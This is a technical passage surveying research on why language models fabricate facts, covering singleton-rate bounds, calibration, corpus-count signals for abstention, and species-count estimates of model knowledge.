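A model can have a low loss and still rarely fabricate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model altered to write only the word "yay" 99% of the time. The altered model fabricates less than 1% of the time, and its loss is higher by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But this model is badly miscalibrated, and further training would easily improve it.

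Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related kind of calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. This is evidence for the premise but doesn't test it directly, because Kalai and Vempala's definition compares the frequencies of statements across all of a model's output. They admit that their version is impractical to compute for many models.

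Post-training often broke the calibration. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example dialogues but became much worse after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics. Base models that reasoned were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up only a modest share of the replies.

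A miscalibrated model can be better or worse than a calibrated one. The memorizing model never fabricates if it abstains whenever it lacks a birthday. Its δ then equals the missing mass, because it abstains on questions that the population's text would have answered with a date, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example, a program with a calculator and a database of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models.

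The 2026 version adds that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, meaning that their output should not match the frequencies in their corpus. Such a model could still be good at judging the chance that its own answers are right, which is the kind of calibration the abstention rule needs.

### Statements outside the training data

A model must be miscalibrated to avoid fabricating, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration is not enough. They keep Kalai and Vempala's world of arbitrary facts and replace calibration with the innovation rate, the total probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data.

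A model that fabricates must innovate, because the corpus contains no false statements. The converse is almost always true as well. Suppose there are K true statements and U statements absent from the corpus. Every absent statement is equally likely to be true, so the chance that any particular one is true is at most K/U. A model that innovates at all gives some probability to at least one absent statement, so it fabricates with probability at least 1 − K/U. With at least 95% probability,

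fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 20K/U).

In the world with a million true statements among a trillion, this means that at least 99.998% of the innovation rate is fabrication. The model can't avoid this by changing which new statements it generates. If it spreads its probability over many of them, nearly all will be false, and if it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no way to pick true ones.

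Das and Srivastava's result covers cases where the earlier theorem gives no minimum. Suppose a model gives statements absent from the corpus a total probability of 0.2, which is also the missing mass, but its probabilities for the seen statements are so far off that its miscalibration is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.2 gives a negative number, so the earlier theorem guarantees no minimum. By Das and Srivastava's result, the model still fabricates at a rate of nearly 0.2. To avoid fabrication, it must stop making statements from outside the corpus. It can abstain instead, since Kalai and Vempala's model counts a document that states no fact as true and already seen.

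The innovation rate is also easier to measure than missing mass or miscalibration, which require indirect estimates. A developer can generate text and check how much of it is absent from the corpus.

Das and Srivastava also do not assume that all absent statements have the same expected frequency in future documents. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's error term grows with the size of the corpus. In the example world, their bound then gives no guarantee for corpora of more than a million documents, which leaves open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate fabrication. The innovation bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so more data doesn't eliminate fabrication if the model keeps innovating.

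Converting the result back to missing mass weakens the bound, because it divides the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 0.2, the guaranteed minimum fabrication rate for a calibrated model is only about two in ten million. The result is therefore most useful when a developer can measure the innovation rate directly.

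Innovation matches fabrication so closely only because the facts are arbitrary. A model also innovates when it correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before, or when it puts a known fact in new words. To reduce the effect of rewording, Das and Srivastava tried counting a statement as new only if a separate program rated it sufficiently different in meaning from everything in the corpus.

Das and Srivastava's main experiment used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of each model's output that was new text closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said could not be a review. This mostly tests whether new strings of words make sense, so it provides little evidence about whether a modern model's new statements are true. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

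The analysis can also include systems that retrieve documents before answering, by treating those documents as an addition to the training data. Fewer statements are then new to the system, but it can still fabricate if it makes claims that go beyond both the training data and the retrieved documents.

### Errors above the minimum

A model's fabrication rate may be much higher than the singleton rate. References to books and articles are a well-known example. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other people cite it, so few references should occur only once in a large corpus. The theorem then gives a minimum close to zero, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information. A database of titles built from the same corpus would be more reliable than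 the model.

A model can also be too simple for the task, however much data it has. One that predicts each word from the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that determines the answer came earlier in the sentence. If the two versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have subtler limits of this kind. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, probably in part because it reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

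Errors in the corpus raise the fabrication rate further, as do questions unlike those in training. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true completion. A fabrication rate above the singleton rate is therefore consistent with the theorem. A rate well below the singleton rate would mean that the model is miscalibrated or that another assumption of the theorem fails.

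The minimum applies to a class of facts and can't be used to identify which answers are false. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, at least 19% of a calibrated model's answers to birthday questions will be wrong, but the errors need not be about people whose birthdays appear once in the training data. The memorizing model is right about those people whenever it answers. Its errors are about people whose birthdays never appear in the data, and the singletons only help estimate how often users will ask about such people.

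## Counting training examples to predict fabrication

The theorem relates a model's fabrication rate to the singleton rate of its training corpus, but nobody knows the singleton rate of facts in the corpora used to train commercial models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (final version published February 2026), Miao and Kearns therefore built training data with singleton rates they chose themselves.

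### Training data with a chosen singleton rate

Their simplest models learned facts about films from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact was a list of six entries: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. To control the singleton rate, they gave each fact a random number of copies and drew 10,000 training statements from them. Most draws were repeats when a few facts had very many copies, and singletons when all the facts had similar numbers of copies.

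These were word-pair models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it. Such a model can join the start of one true record to the end of another, so it might name Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. Each model generated 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, a fabrication rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is possible only if miscalibration is about 50% or more. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these experiments, so the result is consistent with the theorem. However, a forecast based on the singleton rate alone would have been twice the actual fabrication rate. Miao and Kearns considered turning the bound into a forecasting formula but gave up because the coefficients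 varied too much across models and datasets.

They then fine-tuned (further trained) language models from two older families, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates in the data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and fabricated less.

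### Repeating a few examples

Since miscalibration lowers the theorem's minimum fabrication rate, Miao and Kearns tried to miscalibrate models. They trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run on a training set with a singleton rate of about 28%, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times for the rest. The fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%.

The timing that worked for T5 failed for GPT-2.

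| Models | Extra repetition early in training | Extra repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little change in fabrication | less fabrication, by about 40% in T5-Small |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less fabrication | more fabrication |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that repetition helped T5 more than GPT-2 because T5 reads its whole input in both directions before it writes, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. They did not test this explanation. Most current assistants share GPT-2's design, so the 8–10% reduction is a better guide than the 40% to what repetition might do for them. Even that is a long extrapolation, since all four models have fewer than a billion parameters.

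The measure of fabrication also makes the reduction look more useful than it is, because it counts false statements in text the model writes freely. A model that has seen some biographies ten extra times will write those more often, and because they are true, the share of false statements falls even though the model has learned nothing new about anyone else. When the researchers gave T5-Small a name and asked it to complete a fact about that person, its accuracy stayed close to its level before the repetition began. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly. A user who asks about a particular person would therefore gain little from the repetition.

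### Larger models and facts that follow rules

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the singleton rate for two much larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In their main task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to name the exact material. They trained the models on materials listed in a public database in November 2024 and tested them on materials that first appeared in its September 2025 version, which neither model could have seen.

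For both models, higher singleton rates led to more correct answers about the new materials. The same happened in a second task, which was to propose a change to a piece of DNA that would produce a given level of gene activity. The effect persisted when every training set contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, so the variety of the training data did not explain it.

When gpt-oss-20b worked on unseen materials from the 2024 database, it produced both more correct new formulas and more false ones as the singleton rate rose. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not cover correct guesses of this kind, because it concerns arbitrary facts. Chemistry follows rules, so a model can narrow the absent formulas down to plausible candidates. If one candidate in ten is real, the model will make about nine fabrications for every discovery, and if half are real, it will make about one.

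The theorem's miscalibration term also affected these results. When Uzunoglu and colleagues made three or five passes over the same data in the second stage of training, miscalibration grew with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

These singletons were sets of elements that occurred once in training, not individual facts. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so that pair of elements would not be a singleton in a training set that contained both. The researchers also marked an answer correct only if it matched the recorded material, so some "fabrications" may be materials that would meet the requirements. Even so, the experiment shows that a high singleton rate is weak grounds for abstaining when a model can infer the answer, which it cannot do for a birthday.

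### Searching a corpus for one fact

The experiments so far concern whole classes of facts. We can judge a single answer by searching the corpus for the fact it states. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to decide when a model should stop and consult Wikipedia.

One of their test questions asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The model wrote that the director, Xawery Żuławski, is the son of Anna Żuławski. To check this against the corpus, a program first has to identify the two entities and their relation (Xawery Żuławski, mother, Anna Żuławski). Min and colleagues trained a small language model to do this.

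Next, the program should collect other names for each entity, because a search for "New York City" will miss "NYC". It then searches the corpus and counts the passages that mention both entities within a set distance of each other, which Min and colleagues set at 1,000 tokens. They leave the relation out of the search because people phrase it in too many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), whereas names vary less.

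Finally, the program compares the count with a cut-off. Min and colleagues treat any count above zero as support. Here the count was zero, so the system looked up Żuławski's mother and corrected the name to Małgorzata Braunek.

Reading trillions of tokens for every question would take too long, so the search needs an index. The usual kind is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. The left-hand column below is the suffix array for the text "the cat saw the dog".

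| Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The word "the" fills the last two rows, so it occurs twice. To count any phrase, the program needs only the first and last rows that begin with it, and it can find each by repeatedly halving the list. For a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

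Infini-gram is a search engine of this kind that answers queries over trillions of tokens in milliseconds. Its index of the 4-trillion-token corpus behind OLMo-2, a family of open models, takes up about 28 terabytes on disk, and a compressed version takes up about 4 terabytes. Building the full index takes about 100 hours on 128 processors, but searching it needs little memory and no graphics processor.

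The index finds only exact strings, so capital letters, punctuation and spacing all affect the count. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with alternative names by adding up the counts for all of an entity's known aliases in OLMo 3's training corpus, taking care not to count overlapping names twice. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a program that links each mention to a Wikipedia entry. The study excludes facts with a count of zero, because a zero may mean only that the program failed to recognise the name. This is awkward for abstention, since those are the facts we most want to identify.

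### How well counts predict errors

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answer questions less accurately when the entities involved are rare in the training corpus. The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues reported similar weaknesses on less familiar subjects. Later work has confirmed the pattern, sometimes finding very large differences in accuracy between rare and common subjects.

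In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, after checking that highly cited papers also appear more often in two open corpora. They compared the model's list of names with the true list and defined the error rate as the share of all names that appeared on only one of the two lists. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude.

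The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to abstain, so these figures do not measure how often an assistant would volunteer a false author. Nor do they show that the models had never seen the obscure papers. When GPT-4o had to pick the right author list from four, it scored 79% on the least cited papers, after correction for guessing. Its score fell but stayed well above chance when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, so clues such as which researchers work on which subjects may explain some of its success. A low count is therefore a good sign that the model will fail to recall the authors, but it does not reliably indicate that the model has stored nothing about them.

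Even where counts predict errors, they may not separate questions well enough to decide when to abstain. Min and colleagues grouped 1,000 questions by how often the entities in them appear in OLMo-2's corpus. Without any lookup, the smallest OLMo-2 model they tested answered about 12% correctly when the average count was 50 or less, and about 25% correctly when it was higher. Even above 5,000 mentions, accuracy was only 26%. Under a penalty of L = 1, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so the model should abstain in every group, and the count would not change the decision. These questions require combining two or more facts, and a model can fail at that even when it has learned a lot about the entities.

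In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether counts can help tell right answers from wrong ones. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama-INCITE, an open model, and counted how often short token sequences from each question and from the model's answer occurred in that corpus.

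They measured how well each count worked by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers have counts of 900, 40 and 5, and two wrong answers have counts of 60 and 3. The right answer has the higher count in four of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

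Counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On CoQA, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, they were no better than chance. Higher counts from the model's answer went with higher accuracy among rarer answers, but very common answers were often wrong because many were stock phrases. The best single signal on every set was the answer's log-probability, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it wrote.

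Zhang and colleagues then checked whether counts improve predictions based on log-probability. They trained simple classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns show results for a small decision tree, which sorts answers with a short series of yes-or-no tests.

| Question set | Log-probability with one cut-off | Tree with log-probability only | Tree with counts added |
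|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

On NQ-Open, the tree with counts beat the tree without them by 14 points, but it beat a single cut-off by only 8.5, because the tree without counts did worse than the cut-off. Results on this set varied widely from run to run. The tree with counts also used the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. Some of the errors it caught were replies in which the model wrote only "Q:", the marker for a new question. The counts helped spot these, but a developer could find them with a one-line check.

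Zhang and colleagues also found that 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never occur in the corpus. Many of these missing sequences are ordinary English, such as "asked king to send him". Failing to find a particular wording is therefore very weak evidence that the corpus lacks a fact.

### Counting support for the answer

Counting how often a question's entities appear in the training data measures how familiar the subject is, but the count would be the same for each of DeepSeek-V3's three different guesses at one person's birthday. Counting how often the subject and the proposed answer appear together can at least distinguish between different answers.

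Min and colleagues use both types of count. If the entities in a question average fewer than 1,000 mentions in the training data, their system looks up documents before the model starts writing. It then checks every sentence the model writes for pairs of entities that never occur together in that data. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the smallest OLMo-2 model got 20.1% right with no lookups, 25.3% with the best rival method for deciding when to look things up, and 32.7% with corpus counts. Removing the check on joint mentions lowered the score to 27.6%, while removing the check on the question's entities lowered it to 30.2%, so joint mentions contributed more.

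The joint-mention check flagged 190 (49%) of the 385 fabricated sentences found in 400 wrong answers, 200 from each of two question sets. In most of the sentences it missed, the two entities did occur together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them.

A basic weakness of joint counts is that two entities can share a passage for many reasons. A news story about a talk on 15 June puts the speaker's name close to that date without giving anyone's birthday. Joint counts also fail to separate denials from assertions, since a page that corrects a false rumour mentions the same entities as a page that spreads it.

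Min and colleagues tried a stricter version that also searches for the two names with the relation between them as one exact phrase. It flagged 79% of the fabricated sentences and raised the share of correct answers by about two points, but it led to 39–51% more lookups. This is reasonable when a false alarm only causes an extra search. If the system abstained instead, every false alarm on a correct answer would lose that answer. The sample contained only wrong answers, so the 79% can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. It could happen very often, since most true facts never appear in one particular wording.

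Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, found a use for joint counts that comes closer to an abstention rule. They took 719 exam questions that describe a patient and offer five possible diagnoses. A separate model picked out the main symptoms. For each diagnosis d and its symptoms x₁, x₂ and so on, they then calculated a score from counts in the corpus:

score = C(d) × [C(d, x₁)/C(d)] × [C(d, x₂)/C(d)] × …

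C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis occurs, and C(d, x) is the number of times it occurs near the symptom. The score is therefore high for a common diagnosis that often appears near these symptoms. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest score gave the right answer on 46.7% of the questions, compared with 44.1% for OLMo Instruct 7B, which was trained on the same corpus.

The two had similar totals but were often right about different questions. Both were correct on 24.8% of questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The model is thus only a little more likely to get a question right when that question has strong statistical support in the corpus.

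Comparing the two answers is more informative. They agreed on 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those shared answers were right. From the same figures, the model was right on only 31% of the questions where they disagreed. With a penalty of L = 1, answering every question would score −0.12 points per question, while answering only when the two answers agreed would score +0.11. The method needs a list of candidate answers, which ordinary questions, unlike exams, do not provide.

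### A study that found almost no link

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against frequency as a predictor of fabrication. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that gives every medical concept a numeric code. They counted a code as fabricated if it was not in the vocabulary. When they marked the phrases to label, 14% to 19% of the models' codes were fabricated.

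The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models fabricated a code for it was −0.04. The models fabricated codes slightly more often for rare concepts, but a concept's frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation.

The frequencies came from 100,000 other discharge summaries and not from the models' training data. Patient records are confidential, so a concept that is common in them may be rare on the web. More importantly, doctors usually write "hypertension" and not its code. To produce the code, a model must have learned the concept and the number together, and a count of how often the concept occurs in hospital notes does not measure that. The study is good evidence against using whatever frequency happens to be available, but it does not show that a count of concepts with their codes in the training corpus would fail. (The researchers work for a company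 that sells a competing system, though this has little bearing on the correlation.)

### When frequent mention leads to a wrong answer

A high count can also make a model more likely to be wrong. In OLMo-2's training corpus, France appears about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times. A model that chose the more frequent name would wrongly pick France as the larger country.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with sentences comparing the sizes of countries, and tested them at many points during training. At first the models mostly chose the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose whichever country came first or last in the question. Only models that saw enough comparison sentences went on to choose by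 actual size. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared in the text, the preference for familiar names became much weaker.

The same stages appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some tasks and model sizes skipped a stage. The small models never completely lost their preference for familiar names, and late in training they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. For such comparisons, the relative frequency of the two names is more informative than how often either one appears.

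*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a more controlled test with 100 fictional people in pairs. The researchers trained copies of the same model on sentences about these people and varied only how often each name appeared with certain keywords. This changed which person the model later chose when given a pair. Frequency itself therefore caused the change, at least during this extra training.

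Strong associations can also override a fact in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may still pick Einstein because his name so often occurs with "special relativity". On 2,925 questions that required distinguishing similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Models often made these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. Hu and colleagues explain this with a theory about frequency in training, but the error rates alone cannot confirm it.

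In cases like these, the entities are famous and appear together very often, so a rule that abstains when counts are low would not block the wrong answer.

### Corpora that nobody outside can count

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders must use another corpus as a substitute. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's corpus to decide when other companies' models should look things up. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat scored 59.7% with this method and 51.0% with the best rival method, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.0% and 35.9%. Large web corpora evidently overlap enough for this purpose, but the overlap is probably greatest for widely copied facts. A fact that appears on a single web page may be in one company's corpus and missing from another's, and outsiders cannot tell from a substitute corpus whether this is the case.

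Researchers could use open corpora to test Kalai and colleagues' theorem on a real pretrained model, but nobody appears to have published the singleton rate of facts in such a corpus. A suffix array can count any string a researcher searches for, but measuring the singleton rate requires a list of every fact of a given kind, with different wordings of each fact grouped together. A researcher could start with a narrow kind of fact, such as birthdays, and extract every statement of one from the corpus. They would still have to count copies of the same page as one source.

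Counting in a sample of the corpus would save work but would give a misleading count of singletons. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses a random tenth of the documents in OLMo-2's main corpus, which is adequate for comparing common entities with rarer ones. However, a fact stated in one document of the full corpus has a 90% chance of being absent from such a sample, while a fact stated in ten documents has a 39% chance of appearing exactly once. Many of the sample's singletons would therefore be facts that the model saw several times, and the resulting estimate would describe what a model trained on a tenth of the data had missed.

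## Estimating how much a model could say about a subject

Someone who cannot search a model's training corpus can sample the model's answers instead. In 2025, Li and colleagues did this with a method they call KnowSum. They asked nine models for the names of theorems and diseases thousands of times, and treated each distinct name as a species. They then estimated how many more names further prompting would produce, and used the total as a measure of the model's knowledge.

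### From repeated lists to a total

Li and colleagues asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, which gives 600,000 names per model if every reply is complete. In the prompt, they asked for variety and some rarer theorems. For diseases, they asked for 50 names 3,000 times.

A program then looked up the theorems in online reference works and the diseases in the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases and their synonyms. It discarded any name it could not find and merged duplicates, so that two theorem names leading to the same web page counted as one theorem. This produced a table like Corbet's, showing how many items came up once, twice and so on.

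The last step uses this table to estimate what 100 times as much prompting would produce. Li and colleagues used the weighted Good-Toulmin sum that Efron and Thisted had applied to Shakespeare's vocabulary, whose weights are based on coin tosses, here 6, 8 or 10 of them. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results describe older systems.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
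|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

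ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. Li and colleagues regard this as evidence for the method, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT-4o on more text.

The theorems that ChatGPT-4o has yet to name must be very rare in its output. It named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times, which was 5.57% of its valid names, so it gave about 536,000 valid names in total. These included only 974 distinct items, even when Li and colleagues also accepted laws, lemmas, conjectures and the like. The Good-Turing estimate f1/n, the probability that the next valid name is new, therefore can't exceed 0.2%. By these figures, 41% of the model's theorems are still unseen, but at least 998 of its next 1,000 valid names would be repeats.

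### Predicting a hundred times further

Li and colleagues tested the formula by hiding some of the replies and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part. They did not test the hundredfold prediction, which lies far beyond the log n limit. For 600,000 names, that limit is about 13 times the original sample.

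They chose a factor of 100 because the estimates level off at a factor of around 80. The formula levels off whatever the data, so this is not evidence that the models run out of theorems there. With eight tosses, each theorem seen once adds 5.3 to the estimate for ten times as much prompting, 7.6 for 80 times and 7.7 for 100 times, and can never add more than 8. The multipliers for theorems seen more often level off in the same way. If the number of distinct theorems grew as the square root of the number of names, a hundred times more prompting would raise the total about tenfold, but the formula would predict only about a threefold rise.

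*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the shortfall can be. To find out how much training text a model could reproduce word for word, the researchers generated a billion tokens with each of several open models and counted the distinct 50-token strings that also occurred in the training data. GPT-Neo 6B produced 591,475 of them.

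To extrapolate, they simulated drawing strings one at a time, new or old, with probabilities from Good-Turing estimation, and updated the counts after each draw. This put the total at 3.6 million or more, and the method generally gave better lower bounds than Chao's formula. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million strings. The smaller Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B at first, but fell behind as the samples grew.

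KnowSum's totals are also inconsistent with one another, because some categories have smaller estimates than their own subcategories. DeepSeek-V3 has an estimated 241 theorems, but only 203 items when laws, lemmas and the rest are included. For Gemini 1.5 Flash the two figures are 515 and 478. Mistral 7B has an estimated 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body, which is 35% more than its estimated 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The gap between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5 is only 12%, which is too small to establish which of them could name more theorems.

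### Variety of output and knowledge

Even an exact total would count only what a model says in reply to one prompt. Going by the table, Llama 3 3B knows more than five times as many theorems as DeepSeek-V3, a far larger and stronger model. The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 kept giving much the same list. It named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 replies, and even its eighth most frequent theorem came up 26,967 times. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's most frequent theorem came up only 5,008 times, so its low count may partly reflect a smaller sample.)

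Li and colleagues also asked each model 1,000 times to describe one use of language models. DeepSeek-V3 gave 17 distinct uses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696. The paper presents these counts as a measure of diversity, and DeepSeek-V3 probably knew of more than 17 uses. The theorem count can also understate what a model knows. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random choice of tokens all raised the totals without changing what the model had stored.

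Post-training may explain why some strong models score so low. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites several studies in which even leading models gave much less varied output than people, especially after extensive post-training. A repetitive model may still be capable of more varied output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. Many were repetitive, but sampling on that scale also turned up novel ones, and rare or unusual prompts made the poems nearly as varied as human writers' work.

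Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of models' claims without extrapolating far. They had 27 systems write about 155 topics, split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims by meaning. Samples of equal size would have favoured repetitive systems, because a small sample misses more of what a varied system can say. So they reduced the samples for each topic to the same estimated coverage, calculated from n, f1 and f2 with the corrected Good-Turing estimate.

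The score is the exponential of the sample's entropy, which is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the sample. A system that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it scores about 1.2. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones.

Direct questions give the opposite ranking. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests models on obscure facts that they could not work out from other knowledge. It reports that, among models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in measured knowledge. Larger models thus tend to hold more obscure facts while volunteering a narrower range of claims, so a short list of claims is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a subject.

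### Counting the parts of a prompt

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied f1/n and Chao's bound to another kind of output, short prompt fragments. The study examined how well one model can convey a concept, such as "concise wording", to another, which required finding the best possible prompt for that concept. The researchers collected fragments, such as "no filler words", that might improve a model's score when added to a prompt.

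The researchers pooled the fragments from several sampling runs. They used f1/n to estimate the chance that the next fragment would be new, and Chao's bound to estimate how many fragments existed. They then fitted a curve to the model's score as a function of the number of fragments in the prompt, and extended it to estimate how much the missing fragments could add to the score.

Spangher and colleagues checked the curve by fitting it to the first few points and predicting the later ones. The median error was about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, for predictions four to eight fragments ahead. Using the fitted limit as an upper bound is a stricter test, because later scores should almost never exceed it. They allowed later scores to exceed it 5% of the time, but the actual rate was 27%. They reduced this to 2.4%, for predictions up to eight fragments ahead, by requiring the limit to be at least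 as high as the best score so far and fitting the curve to at least eight points. One of the six benchmarks still had a failure rate of 8.9%.

These checks test the curve, not the estimated number of fragments, which was very unstable. For HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the estimate was 337. Leaving out one of the three sampling runs gave estimates from 159 to 498, and using a stronger model to propose the fragments gave 1,061.

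The estimate also depended on how similar two fragments had to be to count as the same. "No filler words" and "cut filler", for example, share one of their four distinct words. When fragments had to share at least half their words to be merged, nearly every fragment counted as new and the supply seemed endless. Lowering the threshold to a quarter made the totals finite. The count made little difference, because on five of the six benchmarks the corrected limit was the best score already observed.

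The paper's main conclusion is that 65 of 1,270 concepts, many of them tied to identity and social groups, may stay hard to convey however large models become. This conclusion is based mainly on a separate extrapolation across models of different sizes. The concepts come from fields such as humour and peer review, and Spangher and colleagues say they don't know whether factual concepts behave the same way.

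### What a total can contribute to abstention

KnowSum discards false names before counting, so its totals don't measure how often a model fabricates. Its estimates for Mistral 7B and ChatGPT-4o are almost the same, at 1,194 and 1,189 theorems. But the published frequencies imply that only about 17,000 of Mistral's names, or 3% of those requested, passed the check, compared with 536,000 of ChatGPT-4o's. The other 97% of Mistral's must include incomplete replies and real theorems that the program failed to match, as well as fabrications. The check also accepted some non-theorems, including "Theorem" and "List of Theorems", which were among the names it counted most often for Mistral. A developer deciding when a model should abstain would learn more from the discarded names than from the total.

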